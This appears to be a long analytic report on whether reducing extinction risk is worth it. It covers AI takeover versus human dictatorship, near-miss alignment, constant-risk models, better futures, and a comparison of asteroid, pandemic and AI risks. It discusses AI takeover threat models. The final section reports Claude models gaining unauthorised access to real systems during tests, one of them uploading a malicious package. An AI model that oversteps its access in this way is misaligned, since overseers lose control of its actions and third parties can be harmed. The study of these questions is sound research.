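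Davidson drew a similar graph and then argued that it exaggerates the effect. Whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects rules and accepts human control, and only partly on whether its long-term aims are good. Developers might give it good aims but fail to make it obedient. By contrast, people who seize power are likely to be unusually self-obsessed, and may be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson also expected them to make more disastrous mistakes, unless they followed an AI's advice.

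The weakest point, as Davidson acknowledged, is the extrapolation from the chatbots of early 2025. Developers may train later systems mostly on automatically scored tasks, such as writing software, which reward persistence and efficiency more than kindness. An AI with those drives might use much of the universe for things that nobody would value. A dictator might also behave better with no rivals left to fear. A commenter on the LessWrong version recalled that several people on that site had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The commenter added that many readers had taken the "might" in the title as a firmer claim than it was.

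This disagreement affects the value of alignment. Suppose a future under broadly shared control is worth +10, an AI takeover +2 and a dictatorship −5. Alignment then gains 8 each time it replaces an AI takeover with shared control, and loses 7 each time it produces a dictatorship instead. On these numbers, alignment does more harm than good if more than about 53% of the averted takeovers end in dictatorship. That would be a very high share, but a much smaller one would still remove a good part of the benefit.

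### How alignment changes futures without a takeover

Alignment research changes how AI systems behave even if they would never have seized power, whereas most work on asteroids has no effect unless an asteroid is coming. Alignment research helps determine whose instructions AI systems follow, which values they promote and how firmly they resist later changes.

Suppose a research programme lowers the chance of a takeover from 10% to 9%, and preventing a takeover gains 8. The direct gain is 0.08. In 90% of worlds, there would have been no takeover even without the programme. If the programme's methods make the future in those worlds worse by 0.09 on average, the side effect is 0.9 × −0.09 = −0.081, which cancels the gain. That 0.09 loss is less than 1% of the value of a future worth +10. An improvement of the same size would about double the programme's value.

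*The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that society does too little to prevent suffering, so AI systems that faithfully served its present values could amplify its moral failings and lock them in. An aligned AI built for people who are content with factory farming might run the farms more efficiently. It might also help people see what is wrong with factory farming, if its makers had designed it to support moral reflection. Research that only makes AI obedient does not determine which of these happens.

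### When partial success is worse than failure

Tomasik argued on his website, Reducing Suffering, that an AI whose goals are close to human values but slightly wrong, which he calls a *near miss*, could cause far more suffering than one that only maximises paperclips. A paperclip maximiser's goal does not involve minds. An AI that aims to create trillions of happy minds but misunderstands happiness might create trillions with severe depression or anxiety.

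The extreme version is an AI that has learned human values perfectly and minimises them because of a reversed sign. Tomasik considered this a toy example, but compared it to a real mistake from the 2016 American presidential election. An aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign meant to call a fraudulent email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". This helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account, and so did more harm than a reply of gibberish would have done.

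Tomasik thought that the risk of a near miss would be close to zero with no alignment research at all, rise as research brought AI closer to human values, and fall again as the methods became reliable. Suppose that an aligned AI is worth +10, a paperclip maximiser 0 and a near miss −100:

| Alignment research | Aligned | Paperclip maximiser | Near miss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0% | +5 |
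| Some | 60% | 38% | 2% | +4 |
| A great deal | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% | +8.5 |

A little research makes matters worse here, even though it raises the chance of success, but a great deal makes them much better. Whether more research is good depends on whether the world has passed the point where the harm peaks, and nobody knows where that point is.

The danger of a reversed sign is greatest for people who mainly want to prevent suffering. If the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the physically possible suffering, preventing all of it would remove far less suffering than a reversal could add. In Tomasik's simple calculation, teaching an AI to care about suffering does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. He did not endorse this as an overall conclusion, and thought wider public concern about suffering was probably good.

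Tomasik also doubted that near misses are clearly worse than other failures. An AI with most human values might avoid causing the most extreme agony, while a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to avoid causing it if doing so were useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness and create very few minds that can feel. He suggested that people worried about near misses could do more by studying how to avoid them than by trying to speed up or slow down alignment research as a whole. For example, they could look for designs in which a mistake in the AI's goals would lead it to make something harmless instead of minds in pain.

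## 2020 to 2026: how much the reduction is worth, and compared with what

Even if preventing extinction is good, an effort to reduce the risk may add little value, and the same money or time may do more good elsewhere. Bostrom thought the future was so large that almost nothing else could do as much good as reducing extinction risk. Since 2020, several writers who accept most of his moral assumptions have argued that he overestimated the gain, or that other work can match it.

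### The value of one safer century

Ord, Adamczewski and Thorstad all worked with the same simple model, and the philosopher David Thorstad explores it at length in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Nothing of value follows extinction. Counted from today, the future is worth

**V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r**

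If humanity gets through this century, it gains a century worth *v* and then faces another future worth *V*. Together these come to *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*. An effort that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through by *f* × *r*, so

**gain = (f × r) × (v / r) = f × v**

The risk, *r*, cancels out of the report's formula because *d* is *f* × *r* and *s* is *v*/*r*. A higher risk gives people more risk to remove but leaves a shorter future to save.

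| | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Value of getting through this century | 5*v* | 100*v* |
| Gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk | 2 points × 5*v* = 0.1*v* | 0.1 points × 100*v* = 0.1*v* |
| Gain from removing one percentage point | 0.05*v* | 1*v* |

Even removing all of this century's extinction risk would gain only one century. With 8 billion people, a century contains 800 billion years of life, so an effort that removes a trillionth of the risk adds less than one year of life in expectation. Such an effort could easily do less good than lifting a few people out of poverty.

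Thorstad also tried more generous assumptions. If the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the hundredth a hundred times as much, and so on, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 0.5*v* when *r* is 20% and 50*v* when it is 0.2%. If all centuries are equally valuable but the risk is cut by a tenth in every one, the gain at an *r* of 20% is only five-ninths of *v*. In these models, a high risk that never falls keeps the value of prevention low, although people often cite a high risk of extinction as a reason to give prevention priority. Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly treat extinction risk as a source of impatience in *The Paradox of Doom*, and conclude that acknowledging the risk weakens the incentive to prevent it.

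### If the danger soon passes

Prevention is worth far more if the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries are safe. Thorstad calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose that the risk is 20% per century for *N* centuries and then falls permanently. Nearly all the gain comes from a better chance of reaching the safe period:

gain ≈ f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × value of the safe future.

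If the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, the safe future is worth about 999*v*. Removing a tenth of this century's risk then gains 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999*v*, or about 16*v*.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 27*v* | 0.1*v* |

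The values in the right-hand column are low because humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving 50 such centuries. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. They should do all they can to stay safe if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown that the danger will be short-lived. Greater wisdom might help, but even a perfectly united humanity would have limited extra reason to reduce the risk. The largest countries already contain more than 15% of the world's people, and many others at least 5%, so unity would multiply the number of people their governments protect by no more than about twenty. Colonies on Mars would protect against asteroids, but not obviously against an AI or a pathogen capable of killing everyone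 on Earth. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued, but his model treats consumption as the cause of the danger, while most people who expect a high risk blame new technology.

These are good reasons not to take a safe future for granted. But Thorstad explicitly leaves out the possibility that advanced AI ends the danger by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage every other risk. Such control might keep the risk low for millions of years, which better institutions or a few colonies probably could not do.

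### How long protection lasts, and how fast value grows

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán modelled risk by year instead of by century and let the protection last for any length of time. In one example, the risk is 20% over the next century, or about 0.22% a year, and then falls to 0.01% a year. Halving the risk for five years adds as much value as 28.6 years of the present world, because it raises the chance of survival by about half a percentage point and the future is worth about 5,100 such years.

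Halving the world's risk is an extreme assumption, so Muñoz Morán also considered an effort that removes only one ten-thousandth of it for five years:

| Assumptions | Gain, in years of the present world |
|---|---|
| Constant risk, constant value | 0.0005 (about 4 hours) |
| One dangerous period, constant value | 0.0089 (about 3 days) |
| Two dangerous periods, constant value | 0.0073 |
| One dangerous period, value growing with the cube of time | 54,600 |

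Adding a second dangerous period removes less than a fifth of the gain, but changing the assumption about growth multiplies the gain by about six million. Value might grow with the cube of time if civilisation spread through space in all directions at a steady speed. The models assume that settlement is good. If it is bad, growth multiplies the harm in the same way. Whether preventing extinction is good or bad therefore matters most under the same growth assumption that makes prevention seem overwhelmingly important to an optimist.

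How long the protection lasts also matters, though with diminishing returns. When risk and value are constant, a cut in risk that lasts 50 years is worth about 47 times as much as one that lasts one year, but extending it from 50 years to 2,000 increases its value only ninefold. Muñoz Morán suspects that few real efforts last longer than 50 years, because laws change and other people would often have taken the same precautions later.

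### When nobody knows how high the risk is

Trammell and MacAskill had noted that a world saved from extinction is probably one where the danger continues. In the constant-risk model, ignoring this can cause a large error. Suppose that the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 1% per century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1*v* in either case. But the average fall in risk is 1.05 percentage points, and the average value of getting through the century is 52.5*v*. Multiplying these averages gives 0.55*v*, more than five times too much. If the effort prevents extinction, there is a 95% chance that the risk is 20% per century, and the expected value of getting through the century is only about 9.5*v*.

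*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a 2024 forum post, goes further and suggests that preventing extinction mostly increases the chance of worlds that are only slightly better than the ones where humans die out soon. This is reasonable if the same danger will return next year, but much less convincing if the danger is a single event, because a world that escapes it may be as likely as any other to reach a very good future.

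*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's estimate that cutting risk by 10⁻⁸ would save 100 million lives. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years, the risk has to stay below about two in a million per century. If the risk is instead a constant 20% per century, and the population is Bostrom's one billion, surviving this century is worth only 5 billion lives of a hundred years each, and the same cut in risk saves 50 lives.

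Thorstad also revised a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined a $250 billion programme that reduces the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, in a world where 10 billion people could otherwise live for a million years. On the highest of their three estimates of the risk (0.5% to 2% per century), the programme would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life. If the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, and the programme helps only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000 on that estimate and to at least $35,000 on the two lower ones. Thorstad puts the cost of the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life.

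Other dangers therefore affect the value of preventing a pandemic, even though the programme does nothing about them. If the total risk is only 1%, and half of it is biological, the cost falls back to $50. The revised figures leave out pandemics that would kill many people without causing extinction, so they understate what the programme would achieve.

### Surviving or flourishing

MacAskill makes a different comparison in *Better Futures*, a series whose second and third essays he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. He divides the expected value of the future into two factors, the chance of surviving this century (*S*) and the value of the future if humanity survives. The second factor is this report's *F*, here measured as a share of the *best feasible future*, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. MacAskill thinks *S* is above 80% and *F* below 10%. Taking those limits as the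 estimates:

| Change | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% × 10% = 8% | — |
| Perfect safety | 100% × 10% = 10% | +2 points |
| *F* rises to 12.5% | 80% × 12.5% = 10% | +2 points |
| *F* rises to 100% | 80% × 100% = 80% | +72 points |

Perfect safety can raise the expected value by at most a quarter, however large the future is. The ceiling depends only on the chance of survival: if *S* were 50%, perfect safety would double the expected value, and if it were 10%, it would multiply it by ten. This assumes that the future is worthless after a catastrophe. If every catastrophe left space open to others, who made equally good use of 84% of it, as in Riché's best guess, perfect safety would add only about 3%. (An AI that took the space for itself would prevent that.)

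MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching a near-ideal future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The island is easier to reach if it is large, if the crew can navigate well, or if they can send several boats. They think the island is small and that people will probably not steer towards it. Future people might abolish war and poverty and still miss out on most of what they could achieve, much as someone in the past might have imagined a wonderful society without noticing its flaws.

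MacAskill also expects improving the long-term future to receive less attention than ensuring survival, because people have selfish reasons to avoid dying but no comparable personal interest in how well people live a million years from now. The American government values a statistical life at about $10 million. For 330 million Americans, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone would therefore be worth about $3.3 trillion.

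MacAskill and Trammell assume that *F* is positive, because otherwise raising *S* would be harmful in their model. The case for raising *F*, like Beckstead's case for changing humanity's trajectory, depends less on that assumption, because raising *F* from −10% to −8% is as valuable as raising it from 10% to 12%.

### Whether futures are either very good or worthless

Improving the future would achieve little if nearly every surviving civilisation became almost ideal. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the term *Dichotomy* for the underlying assumption that almost all futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nobody can move them out of those two groups. If so, people should concentrate on raising the chance of a very good future, roughly as Bostrom's rule recommends.

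One possible reason to believe this is that any decent civilisation might keep improving until it reached its best form. But a dictator with permanent power might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

Dichotomy could also be true if there is a limit to how good a future can be. A hundred billion free and happy people living around one star might then have most of the value any future could have. But few people think there is a similar limit to how bad a future can be. If ten times as many tormented people is ten times as bad, and there are about 10²² reachable star systems, the worst future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Forethought concludes that even a 1 in 10²² chance of the worst future would make survival bad in expectation. So *F* could be negative on a moral view that seems to make a good future easy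 to reach.

Some uses of resources might be thousands of times better than others, which would make everything except the best use nearly worthless by comparison. But different groups might divide space between them. If people who put resources to the best use control a quarter of the galaxies, the future has about a quarter of its possible value, and a political decision that gives them a slightly larger share makes it slightly better.

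Forethought illustrates the danger of ignoring such differences with a choice about world government. Small groups of terrorists can make weapons capable of killing everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove that risk but permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable, by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, then

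gain = 0.01 × (100 − 0) − 5 = −4.

In this case the future is good, the saved world is as good as any other, and nothing follows extinction. This way of preventing extinction still does harm, but only because of its side effect, *q*.

### Will improvements last?

Extinction is permanent, so improvements to the future are worth comparing with survival only if they also last. Most political reforms do not, but *lock-in* may occur this century, fixing some values or institutions for as long as civilisation exists. Forethought thinks this is at least as likely as extinction. Once AI systems can run a government, copy themselves exactly and check the copies against stored originals, they could enforce one constitution indefinitely. The way space is first divided might also last, because the distances between stars could make settlements very hard to conquer.

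A temporary change could become permanent. A dictator who secured ten years of power might use them to secure another twenty, and AI developed during that time might make the regime permanent. Forethought's proposals include requiring governments to renew important treaties regularly, temporarily banning claims to resources in space, and spreading control of advanced AI among several countries or companies.

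The constant-risk model strengthens this case. Survival has astronomical value only if the risk stays very low for a very long time, and a permanent institution is one of the few things that might keep it low. Such an institution would probably also preserve some of its founders' values. If no institution can last that long, improvements will fade, but humanity may also be less likely to survive. A civilisation spread over thousands of stars is a possible exception, because it might be almost impossible to destroy even while its values keep changing.

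MacAskill considers tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort can make, the strongest objection. On his figures, solving the whole problem of poor futures would achieve 36 times as much as solving the whole problem of extinction, but nobody is choosing between complete solutions. If a donation removed one hundredth of the 20% risk of catastrophe, it would raise the expected value by 0.02 percentage points. To do as much good, the same donation would have to raise *F* from 10% to 10.025% and make the improvement last for millions of years. There is no way to measure such a small change, one part in 400, while people who worked on asteroids or nuclear safety would at least know which events they were trying to prevent.

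The figure of 36 also depends on the choice of ceiling. If the best feasible future were half as good as MacAskill thinks, *F* would be 20% and the ratio would fall to 16, even though humanity's prospects had not changed. The comparison strongly supports looking for ways to improve the future, but gives much less support to the claim that anyone has found them. MacAskill concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

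### The debate week of March 2025

The Effective Altruism Forum's debate about extinction and better futures ran from 17 to 23 March 2025. According to the organisers' announcement, users placed their picture on a scale to show how strongly they agreed or disagreed that it was better to work on preventing extinction, and could attach a comment. The question was where the next willing worker or donor would do the most good, not which problem was larger. MacAskill also took part in a written symposium.

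Participants did not reach agreement during the week. In the *Discussion Thread*, several people who favoured preventing extinction thought that improving the future was more important in principle but much harder to do. One added that a vision of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad today, so preserving humanity was safer than shaping what it became. Another expected a far broader coalition to support survival than any ambitious plan for the universe.

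On the other side, one voter argued that many people already had reason to worry about extinction, while few were thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. A critic pointed out that nearly every political movement wants to make the future better. The voter replied that most of them assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years and do not plan for very capable AI becoming common. The critic's point still matters, because rival movements may cancel out each other's efforts, whereas hardly anyone campaigns for extinction.

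Some voters' answers depended on whether they expected the future to be good or bad. One thought it was bad on average, so reducing extinction risk "just multiplies its negative EV" (expected value). Asked why they did not try to increase the risk, they said this would be hard to do without breaking good rules against lying and killing. Another voter thought the future was probably good, but was more confident that improving it would be good, if that was possible at all. This was the week's strongest argument for improving the future, because it does not require settling *F* first.

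### Catastrophes from which the population never recovers

Preventing smaller catastrophes may also rival preventing extinction in value. Parfit's argument about the 99% war depends on the survivors recovering. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, asked whether the population would return to its old path.

They compared each catastrophe's long-run and immediate effects. Suppose that governments care only about people alive now and already divide their spending so that an extra dollar saves equally many of them whichever catastrophe it helps to prevent. For a donor who also counts future people, the value of an extra dollar is then proportional to

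**share of future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost**

Extinction kills everyone alive and eliminates the whole future, so the ratio of the share of the future lost to the share of people killed is 1. A war that kills half of humanity has a ratio near 0 if the population soon recovers. But if the population stays half as large as it would have been, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and preventing the war is as good a use of a dollar as preventing extinction.

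Whether the population recovers depends on how survivors decide how many children to have. In a Malthusian model, limited natural resources hold the population down. After a disaster there is more land for each survivor, so people have more children until the population returns to its old limit. If social norms determine family size instead, survivors have no added incentive to have more children. In the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use for modern societies, the loss can grow. A pandemic that leaves factories intact makes workers scarce and raises their wages, so parents give up more income for time spent raising children. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the ratio of permanent to initial population loss peaks at just under 2.4 for a shock that kills about 35% of people, which implies a permanent loss of more than 80% of the population.

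That figure depends on uncertain estimates, but a simpler result does not. If a war destroys half the people and half of everything they use to produce goods, wages and wealth per person stay the same. Parents then have as many children as they would have had anyway, so the population stays half as large as it would have been. According to Alexandrie's summary, none of the three models predicts recovery after such a shock if it also destroys natural resources in proportion. Even when the Malthusian model does predict recovery, permanently expanding the supply of resources would permanently raise the population, which makes it another alternative to preventing extinction.

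The argument is a good reason to doubt that extinction is uniquely bad, at least over the next few centuries. It is much weaker over millions of years, because it applies theories of family size to societies that may contain digital minds. If energy and hardware limit the number of such minds, half as many founders could eventually fill just as much space. Governments are also unlikely to have divided their spending in the way the formula requires.

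The result would also be a problem for pessimists who support work on extinction risk for its side effects. Tomasik hoped that preventing survivable wars would leave a gentler civilisation. But if those wars would also have made civilisation permanently smaller, preventing them adds lives that a pessimist expects to be bad, and the side effect may not be a benefit.

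## 2026: asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI compared

Trammell's 2018 argument suggests asking, for any cause of extinction, whether the danger is greater in worlds whose futures would be worse anyway. If it is, prevention mostly saves bad worlds, and *s* is lower than *F*. The answer differs between asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI, and it also depends on how people try to prevent each one.

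### Natural events

As in Trammell's example, asteroids threaten peaceful and violent worlds alike, so a world saved from one should be close to average.

Natural events that could kill everyone are also rare. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how rare without listing the dangers, because a list might leave out something that nobody has discovered. They relied on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction is the same every year, call it *μ*, the probability of surviving for *t* years is

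**P = e^(−μt)**

A high extinction rate would make such long survival very unlikely. At about 1 in 14,000 per year, the probability of surviving this long, *P*, is only one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, *P* is one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower, though we can be much less confident of this. Counting from the first members of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the three bounds come to about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

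This calculation could understate the risk. If humans needed a very long time to develop science, anyone able to do the calculation would find a long record of survival behind them, however dangerous the past had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias and found that it is usually small. If species like ours typically died out after 1,000 years, the few that developed science would have done so unusually early, and would look back on a history of about 1,000 years, not 200,000. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias less than doubles the bounds, however slowly science tends to develop.

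The bias is severe only if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. They found this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The bounds also fit the fossil record. Asteroids at least 5 km across strike about once every 6 million years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million. Very large volcanic eruptions may be much more frequent, perhaps one every 17,000 years, but communities in South Africa thrived before and after the worst eruption of the past two million years.

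The low rate also helps to keep *s* close to *F*. After an asteroid impact is prevented, there is little reason to fear that the same danger will soon return, as there is with other catastrophes. On the tightest bound, the expected time until the next natural extinction event is at least 870,000 years. Human-made dangers may end the saved world much sooner, but no sooner than they would end an average world.

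A commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* recalled a related idea from the risk researcher Seth Baum, that it might be better for a violent civilisation to destroy itself before it has weapons that could wipe out the species. The survivors would have to rebuild before a natural disaster killed them. If rebuilding took 10,000 years, the chance of natural extinction in the meantime would be at most about 1% on the tightest bound, 11% on the middle one and 50% on the loosest. The assumption that the rebuilt civilisation would be less violent is probably a weaker point in the argument than the risk of extinction during the wait.

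#### When somebody could have stopped it

An asteroid kills everyone only if it is heading for Earth and nobody deflects it. Its approach is no evidence about what society is like, but the failure to deflect it might be.

In the earlier example, 70% of worlds are peaceful, with futures worth +100, and 30% are violent, with futures worth −100, so *F* is +40. Suppose that every world sees the asteroid coming and has suitable rockets, but that peaceful worlds deflect it 90% of the time and violent ones only 50%. Peaceful worlds that fail then make up 7% of all worlds, and violent worlds that fail make up 15%. A backup mission that succeeded wherever governments had failed would therefore save worlds whose futures are worth (7 − 15) / 0.22 ≈ −36 on average.

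Searching the sky has the opposite effect. If no world would otherwise have a warning, a warning saves the worlds that can act on it. Peaceful worlds that can act make up 63% of all worlds, and violent ones 15%, so *s* is (63 − 15) / 0.78 ≈ +62, which is higher than *F*. Early detection may therefore be worth more than it appears under the usual assumption that the worlds saved are average.

These figures depend on peaceful societies being better at space missions, but a well-organised dictatorship might deflect an asteroid more reliably than quarrelling democracies. A government able to push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it.

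A failed response to a slower disaster would reveal more about the society that failed. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone across a very wide range of environments and exceed people's ability to learn about the threat and respond. After an enormous eruption, survival might depend on whether countries shared food. If everyone died, that would suggest worse things about their society than if an impact nobody saw coming had killed them.

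An extinction could also have both natural and human causes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that a government might mistake a small impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, or that modern travel might spread a natural disease much further than in the past. Given their bounds, anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must think that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, and perhaps by 870.

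### Engineered pandemics

Humanity has no long record of surviving the dangers it has recently created. The little evidence available suggests that they are greater than the natural ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and one in two. If just one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that year would have been more than four times their loosest bound on the natural risk.

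The risk of an engineered pandemic is probably higher when more people want to cause mass death, when biological weapons are easier to make, and when states cooperate badly. Malice and hostility between states are bad signs for the future. How easy the weapons are to make depends mainly on biology, so it is much weaker evidence about how well people would treat each other. How good we should expect the future to be if a pandemic is prevented therefore depends on how that pandemic would have started.

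#### Accident, lone attacker or state

An accident in a civilian laboratory would suggest carelessness and a lot of dangerous research, though a humane society might do such research in the hope of curing diseases. A world saved from such an accident is probably only a little worse than average.

In a population of billions, an attack by one person is very weak evidence about everybody else. The easier the weapon is to make, the weaker a successful attack is as evidence of how common malice is. Suppose that each world has 8 billion people, and that one person in ten billion would try to kill everyone in a peaceful world, compared with one in a billion in a violent world. On average, a peaceful world would have 0.8 attackers and a violent one would have 8. If every attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 55% in the peaceful world and more than 99.9% in the violent one,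 so the violent world is only 1.8 times as dangerous. If just one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the chances are 0.8% and 7.7%, and the violent world is 9.6 times as dangerous.

A state weapons programme would be the worst sign for the value of the future. A government would have prepared to kill on an enormous scale, probably because it feared or hated another, and the same governments might later control advanced AI and the settlement of space. Few governments would deliberately release a disease that could kill their own people, so such a programme would most likely cause extinction through an accidental escape from a laboratory or a last act of revenge in a war. Even if the escape were accidental, the government would have built the weapon deliberately.

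The table applies the earlier example to these cases. The ratios for accidents and states are invented, and those for lone attackers come from the calculation above. The third column assumes a violent world's future is worth +20, which makes *F* +76. The last column assumes it is worth −100, which makes *F* +40.

| How the pandemic would start | Risk in violent worlds, as a multiple of the risk in peaceful ones | *s* if violent futures are worth +20 | *s* if they are worth −100 |
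|---|---|---|---|
| Accident in a civilian laboratory | 1.5 | +69 | +22 |
| Lone attacker, easy weapon | 1.8 | +65 | +13 |
| Lone attacker, difficult weapon | 9.6 | +36 | −61 |
| State weapons programme | 20 | +28 | −79 |

Readers of *Which World Gets Saved* disagreed about which kind of attacker mattered most. One recalled Steven Pinker's observation that terrorism by individuals is very rare, although a person with a car could kill dozens of people with little planning. This reader suggested that if so few people want to do as much harm as possible, it may be better to worry about governments, companies and others who do harm because of bad incentives. Another reader, citing Phil Torres, who writes on existential risk, replied that technology is lowering the skill needed for mass killing, so the past is not a great guide. The first reader remained more worried about skilled groups inside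 governments and companies, but expected the threat to shift towards individuals.

Evidence from 2026 does little to settle this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). So some people do try to misuse AI in biology, but this is far from showing that they want to kill everyone or could do so.

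#### Prevention by surveillance

A government might have to watch everybody to stop every lone attacker. In Forethought's example, a strong world government ends a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently reduces the value of civilisation by 5%, and the loss outweighs the benefit.

That example counts only one century of danger. If the same 1% risk returned every century, humanity would have about a 94% chance of surviving six centuries, so losing 5% of the future's value would be slightly better than leaving the risk in place. Anyone who thinks the weapons will always be easy to make therefore has a stronger case for surveillance than the example suggests.

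But the harm may be far greater than 5%. Officials who can see what any small group is doing can also find their critics, and a ruler could use that power to stay in office permanently. The danger is greatest in violent worlds, where the case for surveillance will seem most urgent. If surveillance turned a future worth +20 into one worth −20, it would be worse than the extinction it prevented, assuming that the future after extinction would be worth 0.

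Other kinds of protection avoid this problem. Forethought notes that a single country, company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or subsidise lighting that sterilises the air. These measures require no surveillance, and they protect people whether a disease comes from an accident, an attacker or nature. They also help against outbreaks that would kill many people without ending civilisation.

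Forethought thinks that if a pandemic killed only humans, another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation, and that there is about an even chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of space. If so, *c* is unlikely to be zero, but its sign is still just as uncertain.

### AI

If the world avoids an AI catastrophe, how good its future is likely to be depends on why the danger was high. The danger may be high because aligning AI systems is technically difficult, which is no evidence that people are cruel or foolish. It may also be high because developers are reckless, which is a bad sign, especially if the same developers will later control very powerful systems.

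Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that developers are equally likely to be careful or reckless, whichever it is. The human future is worth +100 with careful developers and +20 with reckless ones, so *F* is +60. The chance of an AI takeover is:

| | Careful developers | Reckless developers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 1% | 10% |
| Alignment is hard | 10% | 40% |

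If a programme removes the same fraction of the risk everywhere, 82% of the worlds it saves have reckless developers, and *s* is about +34. If it produces a safety method that only careful developers use, every world it saves has careful developers, and *s* is +100. In both cases, alignment is hard in most of the saved worlds, but that does not lower *s* in this example because difficulty has no effect on the value of the future. In reality, difficulty might lower that value. If each new generation of AI is hard to align, a world that survives one will soon face the same problem again, with more chances to get the AI's goals slightly wrong.

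Powerful technology affects *s* differently. It may raise both the risk and the stakes, as Trammell and MacAskill noted, which would move *s* further from zero whether it is positive or negative. Suppose the risk is 20% and the future is worth +100 if computers have great potential, but the risk is 5% and the future is worth +10 if they do not. If the two cases are equally likely, *F* is +55 and *s* is +82. But people could also use the extra computing power to create more suffering. If the two futures are worth −100 and −10 instead, *F* is −55 and *s* is −82.

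#### How the saved world would survive

How humanity survives is also evidence about how good its future will be. Häggström's *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* describes one kind of future in which alignment turns out to be much easier than expected, perhaps requiring no special effort. In another, people stop the race to build superintelligent AI with a moratorium that lasts indefinitely or until they have guarantees that continuing is safe.

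In the first of these futures, there may have been no catastrophe for safety work to prevent. The second requires rival companies and states to restrain themselves for a long time, so if a moratorium saves the world, they have shown that they can cooperate. Such a world is more promising than the average endangered world, as long as the moratorium does not depend on permanent authoritarian control.

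A commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* guessed in 2018 that thinking carefully about saved worlds would lead people to emphasize AI more and nuclear war less. The commenter also expected less support within AI safety for approaches that might produce "almost aligned" systems. Both guesses look reasonable, although the first depends heavily on what an AI would do with the universe.

Nielsen (2025), a researcher at the Astera Institute, raised a different problem in a talk about disagreements over AI risk. He argued that the fundamental danger is the power AI will confer, which will make other dangerous technologies easier to create even if no AI escapes human control. He also thought that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities while doing nothing to reduce that danger. If he is right, an alignment programme might lower the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage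 point but raise the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic by half a point. It would then lose about half its benefit, if the two catastrophes were equally bad and would prevent equally good futures.

#### Evidence from 2026

Some of the year's news suggests that AI is difficult to control. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the tests as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository despite considerable evidence that the repository was real. The company blamed reasoning biased towards continuing and recklessness in pursuit of the task, but could not find a single root cause. Its tests before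 release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

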